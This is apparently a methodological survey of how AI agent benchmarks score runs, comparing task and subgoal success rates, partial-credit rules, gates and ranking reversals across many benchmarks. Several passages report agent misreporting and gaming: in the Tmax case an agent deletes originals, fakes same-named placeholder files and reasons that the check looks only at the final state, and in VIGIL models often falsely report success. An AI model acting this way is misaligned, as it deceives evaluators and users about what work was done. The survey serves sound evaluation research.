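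Yang and colleagues reward an agent for the number of checks it passes rather than the share, so passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. They designed harder tasks to have more checks and intended each check to represent a similar amount of work. If a task's work is split into smaller checks than intended, that task has more influence over what the agent learns.

Other results suggest that the choice of intermediate rewards strongly affects success. In *ERA* (2025), adding subgoal rewards and rewards for good behaviour raised success on household tasks from 46% to 60%, but either kind alone helped only a little. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that started at 0.29 on a text game reached 0.41 when rewarded only for finishing. One set of intermediate rewards left it at 0.29, and a denser set raised it to 0.58. With a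 different learning algorithm, both sets reached 0.55, so the effect of the first set depended on the algorithm.

One safeguard is to reward intermediate steps only if the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) does this when training models to judge long answers with the help of search tools. The models searched too much when intermediate steps were rewarded regardless of the final result, and too little when only the final result was rewarded. Another safeguard is to leave partial credit out of the evaluation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives agents partial credit for useful questions during training but evaluates them only on the final outcome and the cost of their questions, so they can't raise their scores merely by collecting partial credit.

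### Undone work and damage

An agent can complete part of a task and later undo it. The agent keeps credit for that part if the benchmark scores the best state reached during the run, but loses it if the benchmark scores only the final state.

| What the agent does | Score for best state | Score for end state |
|---|---|---|
| Adds four documents and stops | 80% | 80% |
| Adds four, then deletes three of them | 80% | 20% |
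| Adds all five, then deletes one | 100% | 80% |
| Adds four and deletes a colleague's unrelated file | 80% | 80% |

The end state is usually what the user gets, so it is better for judging the result. The best state better shows what the agent can do. In the second row, it shows that the agent could add four documents and that the problem came later. The difference between the two scores shows how much work the agent undid. But a benchmark that used the best state for task success would count the third run as complete, although a document is missing.

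Some benchmarks score some subgoals by whether the agent ever achieved them and others by the state at the end. In *LOLPlay*, a kill still counts if the agent's character dies afterwards, but a requirement to finish with half its mana is checked at the deadline. In one run, the agent killed the required monster, died 12 seconds later, and kept credit for one of three subgoals.

Checking only the end state can also miss harm that the agent has repaired. If an agent takes a website offline for ten minutes and then restores it, the final state looks fine. Odmark and colleagues therefore deduct credit for new problems that occur at any time during the run, although they wait until the end to check whether the original fault is fixed.

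Neither method detects the deleted file in the last row, because no subgoal covers it. If the agent had added all five documents and still deleted the colleague's file, it would have scored 100% on both subgoal success and task success.

*Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that had to extract figures from a set of financial documents. It accidentally deleted the originals, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. It wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation probably checked the final state. The run scored zero, but it would have passed a check that looked only for files with the right names.

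Shepard and Salimans add checks for unwanted effects, such as emailing the whole company instead of one person. These checks cover only the kinds of harm their designers anticipated. Even when a check catches serious damage, averaging over subgoals may lower the score very little, so some benchmarks use gates or separate violation scores.

### Knowing when to stop

A list of subgoals often leaves out whether the agent knows it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in simulated homes. The agent sees only what is in front of it and gets no confirmation that an action worked. It has to end each run with a report, such as "success", "fail" or, if the task is to check a lamp, "on" or "off".

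VIGIL has two all-or-nothing scores. World-state completion is the share of runs that end with the goal achieved. Benchmark success is the share that also end with a correct final report. The last column is benchmark success divided by world-state completion.

| Model | Goal achieved | Goal achieved and correctly reported | Share of achieved goals correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 98% |
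| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 81% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 84% |

Doubao and InternVL achieved the goal about equally often, but their success rates differ by almost 20 points. InternVL achieved the goal in 399 runs but never made a report in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around until it ran out of steps. The two models would score about the same on a measure based only on the state of the world.

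Other models made the opposite mistake of falsely claiming success. Claude Sonnet 4 did so at the end of 69.9% of its runs, compared with 24.6% for Gemini. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The agents may have misjudged the situation, or they may simply have used "success" to end the run, but the data can't show which.

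To test whether navigation problems caused the failures, the researchers told agents when an object was too far away or their path was blocked. Doubao's benchmark success rose by 12.6 points. InternVL ran into far fewer obstacles, but its success rose by only 1.5 points. The share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report fell by 23 percentage points, but it more often made no report at all, and its success rose by less than 1 point.

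World-state completion can also give credit without progress. In one of the eight kinds of task, the agent only has to look at an object and report its condition, so it counts as having achieved the goal if the object is in view at the end. These tasks made up 116 of the 292 runs in which GPT-5.4 achieved the goal. A report can also be marked wrong because of its wording rather than poor judgement. The model RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 94.4% for world-state completion on these tasks and 0% for benchmark success because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of "on" or "off".

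How much a missing report matters depends on whether anyone is watching. If a person asks a robot to turn on a lamp and sees it light up, the job is done, although the robot may waste time or undo its work if it carries on. If nobody is there, the report may be the only way to know the lamp is on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report may cause failures that wouldn't occur if the agent only had to stop.

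## When do the two rates rank systems differently?

The two rates rank systems differently when one system completes more subgoals on average but another completes more whole tasks. They ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in opposite orders on MineCEraft's construction problems, and did the same with newer models on computer-use and banking tasks. On some other benchmarks, the two rankings are almost identical. Whether the rankings differ depends largely on how each system's missed subgoals are distributed, since they can be concentrated in a few runs or spread across many.

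### How far apart the two rates can be

Suppose every task has m equally weighted subgoals. The task success rate T can't be higher than the subgoal success rate S, but there is also a lower limit. Every failed run misses at least one subgoal, which costs it at least 1/m of its credit. The average loss over all runs is therefore at least (1 − T)/m:

1 − S ≥ (1 − T) / m

Rearranging this and adding the upper limit gives

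1 − m(1 − S) ≤ T ≤ S

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

If a task has five subgoals and an agent's subgoal success rate is 90%, its task success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. In 100 runs, the agent misses 50 of 500 subgoals. If each miss falls in a different run, 50 runs fail. If the misses all fall in the same ten runs, only ten runs fail.

The table shows the lowest possible task success rate for other values. The highest is always S.

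| Subgoal success rate (S) | 2 subgoals | 5 subgoals | 10 subgoals | 27 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 73% |

If tasks differ in size, setting m to the largest number of subgoals in any task gives a safe lower limit. If subgoals have unequal weights, the smallest weight replaces 1/m.

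### A reversal with five subgoals

System A meets four of five subgoals in every run. System B meets all five in half of its runs and only one in the rest. A has the higher subgoal success rate, 80% against 60%, but its task success rate is 0%, against 50% for B.

The table shows the share of each system's runs that met at least a given number of subgoals.

| System | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
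|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The subgoal success rate is the average of the five columns, because a run that met three subgoals counts in three of them. The task success rate is the last column. The two rates can therefore rank two systems in opposite orders only if one system leads in the last column and the other leads in at least one earlier column, as here.

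System A might be an agent that completes every step except sending the finished report, while System B might do half of the tasks well and fail at the other half. Fixing that one omission could raise A's task success rate from 0% to 100%, whereas B would have to learn tasks it can't do at all.

Two systems can also tie in the last column but differ in the others, as two model settings did in LOLPlay. If every subgoal is independent and equally hard, as the power law assumes, the system with the higher success rate per subgoal leads in every column, so the ranking cannot reverse.

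### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding the right amounts in receipts, emails and bank records, and filling in a form on an old web portal. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by a language model. The researchers host their own copies of 31 web services so that every run can start from the same state.

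A task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. Programs inspect the final state of the files, applications and websites, so the agent can work in any order. A judge model handles checks that are hard to program, such as whether an email suits its context, and these account for 11.5% of the total score. Before release, two people completed each task, and the researchers ran several strong agents to look for loopholes and for correct work that the checks rejected.

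"Binary completion" is the task success rate. The "partial score" is a subgoal success rate. Its checkpoints are weighted, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. The table shows the results at release in June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. Batched actions let a model make several moves in one step. The last column uses the formula for F from the first section.

| Model | Actions | Binary completion | Partial score | Partial score in failed runs |
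|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | single | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
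| Qwen 3.7-Plus | single | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

The nine rows make 36 pairs. In four of them, the row with more completed tasks has the lower partial score. All the rows in these four pairs have partial scores between 48.9% and 49.5%. Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.88.

The largest of the four reversals is between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with batched actions. Opus completed 5.2 percentage points more tasks, or five or six of the 108, but its partial score was 0.6 points lower. This is better described as a tie on partial credit and a modest lead for Opus on completed tasks, and with so few tasks even that lead could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that Opus's advantage comes from turning progress into finished tasks rather than from making more progress. GPT-5.5 reached nearly the same partial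 score with about a quarter of the output tokens.

The researchers also examined one run per task for several models. GPT-5.5 earned no credit in 19% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in 31%. So GPT-5.5 more often got somewhere, while Opus slightly more often got everything right. (These were probably Opus's single-action runs, in which it led by only one completed task.)

None of the models in the paper's comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. On those tasks the models all tie at zero on task success rate, so only partial credit could rank them.

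#### Qwen-CUA-Max and Claude Opus 4.8

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, appears to show the two rates ranking the top systems differently. Its largest model, Qwen-CUA-Max, which works only from screenshots and acts through the mouse and keyboard, scored 21.2% on binary completion and 53.3% on partial credit. Opus 4.8 with batched actions scored 20.6% and 54.8%.

These results do not show that either system is better. The 0.6-point lead on binary completion is about two thirds of one task. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of the 108 tasks (22 tasks would be 20.4% and 23 would be 21.3%), so the figures may average several runs or exclude some tasks. The 1.5-point difference in partial credit is equivalent to about 1.6 tasks and is hardly more reliable, because *OSWORLD 2.0* gives Opus 4.8's best partial score as 54.8% in its results table and 54.2% in its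 text.

The smaller Qwen-CUA model is a better example. It completed 18.5% of the tasks, about six more tasks than GPT-5.5, but its partial score of 48.4% was 1.1 points lower.

#### Scores since the release

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen a lot since June. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSIAgent*, describe a system in which open-source models practise in the software and keep notes before the test. They report results on a set of 82 tasks that run offline. Four of the newer entries in their comparison have both scores, and the order is the same on each:

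| System | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| RSIAgent | 42.7% | 79.0% |
| RSIAgent without practice | 37.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.1% | 64.1% |

The gaps between neighbouring rows are mostly wider than those between the rows that changed places in June. But Zhu and colleagues copied most of the other systems' scores from other reports, and Steel, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, warns that published results mix different releases, step limits and graders.

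Some systems have only one score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 72.6% for OSWorld 2.0, which Zhu and colleagues list as a partial score with no binary score. GPT-6 Astra's partial score is just above that of RSIAgent without practice, but it could have completed more or fewer tasks than several of these systems.

### Rescoring the same runs in MESSIER

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, avoid the problem of mixed sources by scoring the same runs in more than one way. They collected 923,158 records of agent evaluations from 30 benchmarks. Only three of these benchmarks come with several separate check results per task:

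- HarveyAI-Lab has 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each, and a judge model decides all of them.
- τ²-bench tests customer-service agents on 375 tasks with about 1.5 checks each.
- TheAgentCompany has 175 office tasks with about 3 checks each.

For each run, the researchers calculated the strict result and the share of checks passed. They then averaged both measures for each agent and compared the rankings. They also counted near passes, which are failed runs that passed at least 80% of their checks.

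| Benchmark | Agents | Strict success | Share of checks passed | Near passes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 8.2% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 0.986 |

The scoring rule barely changes the rankings on any of the three benchmarks, though it greatly changes the scores on HarveyAI-Lab, where agents passed more than a quarter of the checks but completed almost no tasks.

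However, the correlation for HarveyAI-Lab is based on very few successful runs. Five agents attempted each task once, so there were at most 5,000 runs, and the unrounded success rate of 0.17% means that at most eight succeeded. The correlation of 0.975 is what a single tie between two agents produces, whereas swapping two neighbouring agents would lower it to 0.9. The most likely explanation is that two agents had no complete successes. The five models also range widely in ability, from GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes the two measures more likely to rank them in the same order.

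Two rankings of 18 agents can be highly correlated and still differ in many small ways. In TheAgentCompany, seven separate pairs of neighbouring agents could swap places and the correlation would still round to 0.986. Someone choosing between two similar agents could therefore get a different answer from each measure, even though the overall rankings look almost the same.

The near-pass figures depend heavily on how many checks each task has. A failed run can have passed 80% of its checks only if the task has at least five, so near passes are bound to be rare on τ²-bench, where most tasks have one or two. Its near-pass rate of 0.0% therefore doesn't show that its failed runs were far from success.

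Krsteski and colleagues say the correlations describe the observed runs and are not general estimates of how scoring affects rankings. They call for tests with more agents and benchmarks.

### Wider reversals on two other benchmarks

Some of the missing cases appear in results on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical applications with a command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the official WeaveBench scores for several combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

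| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenClaw | 40 (35.1%) | 0.482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hermes Agent | 32 (28.1%) | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 17 (14.9%) | 0.299 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | OpenClaw | 1 (0.9%) | 0.318 |

The first two rows use the same model, so changing the software alone reversed the order. In the last two rows, GPT-5.5 completed 16 more tasks than Qwen3.5 but had a slightly lower mean score. Anyone who saw only the mean scores would think the two were about equally capable, although Qwen3.5 almost never finished a task.

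Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, also shows a wide reversal in ranking between the two rates. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on 67 of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29 and Claude Fable 5 completed 25, but Fable 5 had the higher partial score, 71.1% against 64.0%. Fable 5's failed runs received 54% of the credit on average, compared with 37% for Opus 4.8. These figures come from different reports, so the agents may have worked under different conditions.

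The same table has a closer reversal that affects the paper's main claim. According to the abstract, RSIAgent enables open-source models to outperform GPT-6. On Agents' Last Exam, RSIAgent has a higher partial score than GPT-6 Astra (84.8% against 82.3%), but it completed 34 tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 35. A difference of one task is no evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better, but the abstract's claim holds on this benchmark only when systems are ranked by partial score.

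### Bank-World

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives enough detail to show where such reversals come from. Four recent models attempted 50 tasks, such as reconciling accounts or paying suppliers, at two simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In half of the tasks, the agent gets a single assignment. In the other half, it works with a simulated bank employee who supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions.

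A full pass requires the agent to meet every scored requirement. The reward gives partial credit, but some requirements are gates, so failing one, for example by paying before approval, sets the whole reward to zero. Each row of the table covers 200 attempts.

| Tasks | Model | Mean reward | Full passes | Partial reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single assignment | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 110 | 19 | 71 |
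| Single assignment | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 77 | 28 | 95 |
| Single assignment | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 84 | 4 | 112 |
| Single assignment | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 68 | 11 | 121 |
| With employee | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 88 | 21 | 91 |
| With employee | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 73 | 31 | 96 |
| With employee | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 85 | 3 | 112 |
| With employee | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 73 | 13 | 114 |

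Gemini has a higher mean reward but fewer full passes than Opus in the first group and Sol in the second, because it earned more partial rewards. Judging from the table, attempts with a partial reward earned about 0.9 on average, so they passed every gate and missed something minor. In the first group, Gemini passed every gate in 105 attempts and Opus in 88, but Gemini missed a smaller requirement in 28 of those attempts and Opus in only four.

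Gemini and Grok also tie on full passes in the second group, with 73 each, although Gemini's mean reward is 0.084 higher.

The lead on mean reward in the second group also depends on who does the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the requirements that programs couldn't check, and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the same attempts again. With Sol as judge, Opus led Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510. With Opus as judge, Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566. Opus had the most full passes under both judges. (Both judges were also among the models under test, but Opus lost its lead on mean reward under its own grading, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation.)

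The judges agreed on 96.4% of the requirements they assessed in this group and on 98.6% of the full passes. Even a few disagreements can matter for the mean reward, because a changed verdict on a gate can move an attempt from zero to about 0.9. Such a change doesn't affect the number of full passes if the attempt also failed another requirement.

None of these reversals is statistically conclusive. With 25 tasks per group, the 95% intervals for mean reward are wide, for example 0.39 to 0.63 for Gemini and 0.27 to 0.61 for Sol in the second group. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Rupawalla found support only for Sol's leads on single assignments, over Grok and Opus in mean reward and over Grok in full passes. All comparisons in the second group were inconclusive.

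### Partial credit for an acceptable decision

The lowest correlations come from *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which measures something slightly different. The study tested eight models on 115 cases in which the obvious decision is often wrong and the decisive evidence is on another page. An agent might have to decide whether to approve a refund, ban a forum user or undo an edit to an encyclopedia. Fifty of the cases were from an online shop, 35 from Wikipedia and 30 from a copy of Reddit.

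Each case ends in one decision. The best decision earns 1 point, an acceptable substitute earns 0.8, and anything else earns 0. If an order is fraudulent and the agent should deny it, for example, passing the case to a human earns 0.8, because the fraud still doesn't go through. When the researchers removed the credit for substitutes, the rankings before and after had these correlations:

| Setting | Rank correlation |
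|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.94 |
| Online shop | 0.58 |
| Wikipedia | 0.33 |

On Reddit, credit for substitutes raised every model's score by about the same amount, so the order hardly changed. In the other two settings, some models gained far more from it than others. In the shop cases, GPT-5.1 scored 32.4% with this credit and 10.0% without it, while Mistral Small 4 scored 34.0% with it and 26.0% without it. These figures imply that GPT-5.1 made the best decision in 5 of 50 cases and an acceptable one in 14, while Mistral Small 4 made the best decision in 13 and an acceptable one in 5.

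This partial credit is for completing the task in a different way, by escalating the case, and not for meeting some of its subgoals. An agent that meets four of five subgoals has left something undone. The strict score isn't clearly better either, since a shop might be happy with an agent that passes doubtful cases to a person. Reviewers agreed with the classification of substitutes in 94% of the 50 decisions they checked. The correlations of 0.33 and 0.58 are therefore good evidence that a rule for partial credit can reorder models, but they shouldn't count as estimates of how often subgoal and task success rank models differently.

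### When the order is likely to hold

A lead on subgoals guarantees a lead on completed tasks only if it is very wide. By the limits derived above, the leader is certain to complete more tasks if

m × (1 − S of the leader) < 1 − S of the other system

The leading system must miss less than 1/m of the share of subgoals that the other system misses, where m is the number of subgoals per task. If the weaker system misses 20% of its subgoals, the leader must miss fewer than 10% on tasks with two subgoals, fewer than 4% with five, and fewer than 0.7% with 27. The order is therefore more stable when tasks have few subgoals.

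In practice, much smaller leads are often enough because systems tend to fail in similar ways. The formula for F can be rewritten as

1 − S = (1 − T) × (1 − F)

so the share of subgoals that a system misses is its failure rate multiplied by the share it misses in failed runs. If two systems have the same F, the one that fails less often must lead on both rates.

How similar F has to be for the order to hold depends on how often the systems fail. If one fails in 5% of runs and the other in 10%, the order holds unless the first system's failed runs miss more than twice as much as the second's. But if the failure rates are 82% and 87%, as they were for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, the order reverses if the first system's failed runs miss about 6% more than the second's. Reversals therefore happen most easily when all the systems fail most of their tasks, which is also when benchmark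 designers have the most reason to use partial credit.

In Bank-World and on Agents' Last Exam, systems that led another by 7 or 8 points in partial credit completed fewer tasks than it did. A lead of that size is therefore weak evidence about which system finishes more often, particularly if the two use different models or agent software. The results of MESSIER suggest that the two rates are much more likely to rank agents in the same order when the group's abilities differ widely, even with 60 checks per task.

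## Which scoring rule should be used, and how should results be reported?

Several benchmarks use scoring rules that fall between the task success rate and the subgoal success rate. These rules differ in how much extra credit they give a complete run and in which missed subgoals lower the score most.

Suppose an agent has to add a slide with a sales chart to an existing presentation. There are five subgoals:

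- The new slide contains a chart.
- The chart shows the right figures.
- The slide has a title.
- The chart's font matches the rest of the presentation.
- The other slides are unchanged.

The first two are critical, meaning the slide is useless without them. The other three are desirable. Run 1 meets all five subgoals, and run 2 misses only the title. Run 3 plots the wrong figures but gets everything else right. In run 4, the agent opens the presentation and stops, so it meets only the last subgoal.

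### Extra credit for finishing

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, introduced a rule that gives half the credit for progress and half for completion. Their benchmark is set in a simulated software company, and each checkpoint earns points according to its importance. The score for a run is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × full

Here "full" is 1 if the run passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With five equal subgoals, the first four the agent completes add 0.1 each to the score, and the last adds 0.6, whichever subgoal it is. Runs 2 and 3 both score 0.4.

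Averaged over tasks, this score is halfway between the weighted subgoal success rate and the task success rate. The best agent in the paper, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Its weighted subgoal success rate was therefore 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%. A reader who mistook the 39.3% score for that rate would underestimate the agent's progress by 9 percentage points.

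### Thresholds

A threshold rule counts a run as a success if it meets a large enough share of the subgoals. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 1,000 questions to answer with tools such as databases, maps and search engines. A judge model compared each answer with a list of factual claims (4.7 on average) and scored each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. An answer passed if its mean score was at least 0.75.

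The resulting pass rate looks like a task success rate, but it counts some incomplete answers as passes. Its strictness also depends on the number of claims. An answer passes if it misses one claim out of four but fails if it misses one out of three. The table shows how five of the models did under three thresholds, with their ranks among all 20 in brackets.

| Model | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% |
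|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% (1) | 78.2% (3) | 61.8% (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% (2) | 75.3% (6) | 56.4% (6) |
| Muse Spark | 89.6% (3) | 82.2% (1) | 71.2% (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% (7) | 70.6% (7) | 48.9% (11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% (9) | 69.5% (10) | 55.0% (7) |

Bandi and colleagues defend using a single headline threshold because the model rankings at 50% and 75% have a correlation of 0.965. This is reasonable for the leaderboard as a whole, but less so for models with similar scores. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet have almost the same average score (0.785 and 0.780), but GPT-5.4 leads by 3 points at the lowest threshold and trails by 6 at the highest, where an answer with four or fewer claims passes only if every claim is fully correct.

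### Gates and penalties

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web searches, averages the parts of a task only if every critical part is complete:

- If any critical part scores less than 1, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is the average of the non-critical parts, or 1 if there are none.

In one task, the agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and each piece earns partial credit, so four suitable pieces score 0.8 if the total is within budget and 0 if it isn't. The rule also applies within each part, so a wardrobe counts only if it meets all of its own requirements. Some parts depend on earlier ones. An agent that has to find a paper and then its first author's email address gets credit for neither if it finds the wrong paper.

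Meeting critical parts adds nothing to the score when there are non-critical parts to average. In the slide example, run 2 therefore scores 2/3 for meeting two of the three desirable subgoals, and run 3 scores 0.

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, object that this rule often gives no credit for useful progress. In one of their 120 PowerPoint tasks, an agent had to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. It drew the new circle, but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related diagram. The gate would give it 0. They use this formula instead when a task has both kinds of subgoal:

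score = max(0, critical − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical))

"Critical" and "non-critical" are the average scores of the two kinds of subgoal. If a task has only one kind, the score is the plain average. Run 3 now scores 0.5 because it met one of the two critical subgoals. Run 4 scores 0 because non-critical subgoals can only lower a score. An idle agent therefore no longer gets credit for leaving things unchanged.

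To test their scoring, Gandhi and colleagues had people produce two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, with deliberately different amounts of progress. The scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77 with the intended levels. They fell in the expected range for all the attempts with no progress, 44% of those with some progress, 62% of those with significant progress and 89% of the perfect ones. The evidence is therefore weakest for partly finished work, which is where the choice of formula matters. The main results don't include the same test for the gate, so they can't show which rule agrees better with people.

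A gate is appropriate for failures that other progress can't make up for, such as emailing confidential data, but not for ones that someone can correct, such as wrong figures in a chart. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the rest of the score by 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action. A gate needs reliable checks because one wrong verdict changes the whole score. In the paper's tests, a judge model that read the full conversation and the grading code missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that programs had detected.

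### The same four runs under every rule

| Run | Subgoals met | Plain fraction | Half credit for finishing | 50% threshold | Gate, then average | PPT-Eval's penalty | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: complete | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: no title | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3: wrong figures | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4: nothing done | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
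| Average | | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The same work scores anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on the rule. (Crafter's geometric mean is omitted because it can't be calculated for a single run.) Only the gate and the penalty give different scores to a missing title and wrong figures. Both rely on someone's decision in advance about which subgoals are critical, and a different decision would change the scores.

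The threshold gives the highest average because it rounds runs 2 and 3 up to 1. It is also the only rule whose scores don't show how many runs were complete. Under the others, a run scores 1 only if it meets every subgoal, so readers can still calculate the task success rate from the individual scores.

### Checklists that allow for missing evidence

All these rules require a verdict on every subgoal. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) let the judge abstain. They worked mainly with SkillsBench, an 87-task benchmark that tests whether written procedures, called skills, help agents.

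A language model first writes a checklist for each task from its instructions and the benchmark's official tests, without seeing any runs. Every item must quote the instructions word for word, and a program rejects items with false quotations or references to tests that don't exist. This produced 713 items, with a median of eight per task. A second model then reads the log of a run and labels each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may rely only on tool outputs and file contents, so an agent's claim that it finished doesn't count. Each run gets three scores:

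- Partial credit: yes / (yes + no)
- Perfect: 1 if no item has the label "no", and 0 otherwise
- Evidence coverage: (yes + no) / all items

A run with three yeses and seven abstentions gets 100% partial credit and counts as perfect, but its evidence coverage is 30%. Without the coverage score, it would look the same as a run with ten yeses.

The researchers can also add the official test result as one more item. In one run, the log contained evidence for all nine items but the saved file failed the official tests, so the added item lowered the score from 9/9 to 9/10. If the tests pass, a script marks every item the tests cover as met.

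Qin and colleagues first tested the score without this step, on 4,455 runs. They calculated how often a run that had passed the official tests scored higher than one that had failed, counting ties as half, so chance would give 50%. The figure was 68.9% for the checklist and 61.9% when the same judge model gave each run one overall score. A paired comparison on the same runs estimated the checklist's advantage at 5.6 points (95% interval −0.2 to 11.8), which is modest evidence that the checklist better distinguishes passing from failing runs.

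Five people also assessed 96 runs from 12 tasks before seeing the checklists. When they preferred one run of a task to another, the checklist ranked the two runs the same way 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the overall score. The checklist's correlation with their ratings of progress was only 0.38, though the raters also agreed only moderately with each other.

The method's main use is to detect changes that leave the final result the same. In 879 of 1,946 pairs of runs, one with a skill and one without, both runs failed. Partial credit rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these 879 pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Task success would show none of these changes, and averaging the partial scores would hide most of them because the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

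Repeated scoring by the same judge model was consistent (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but scores from a different judge model had a rank correlation of only 0.615 with the original scores. When the researchers replaced the decisive evidence for an item with a wrong value, the judge still returned "yes" about 22% of the time.

Logs don't always contain the evidence the judge needs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs got the same score. Results were better on Terminal-Bench, where the successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in two. Where official tests exist, this kind of score is useful alongside them but doesn't replace them well.

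### Repeated attempts

An agent can get very different results from one attempt to the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve agent configurations, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst success rates for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be due to chance.

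Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m runs at a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. An agent that succeeded in six of ten runs on a task has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 17% for that task. The benchmark's score is the average of these values over tasks, calculated separately for each metric.

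Pass@k and pass^k can distinguish agents with the same success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs, but one always completes the same half of the tasks while the other has a 50% chance at every task. The first has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 50%, and the second has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

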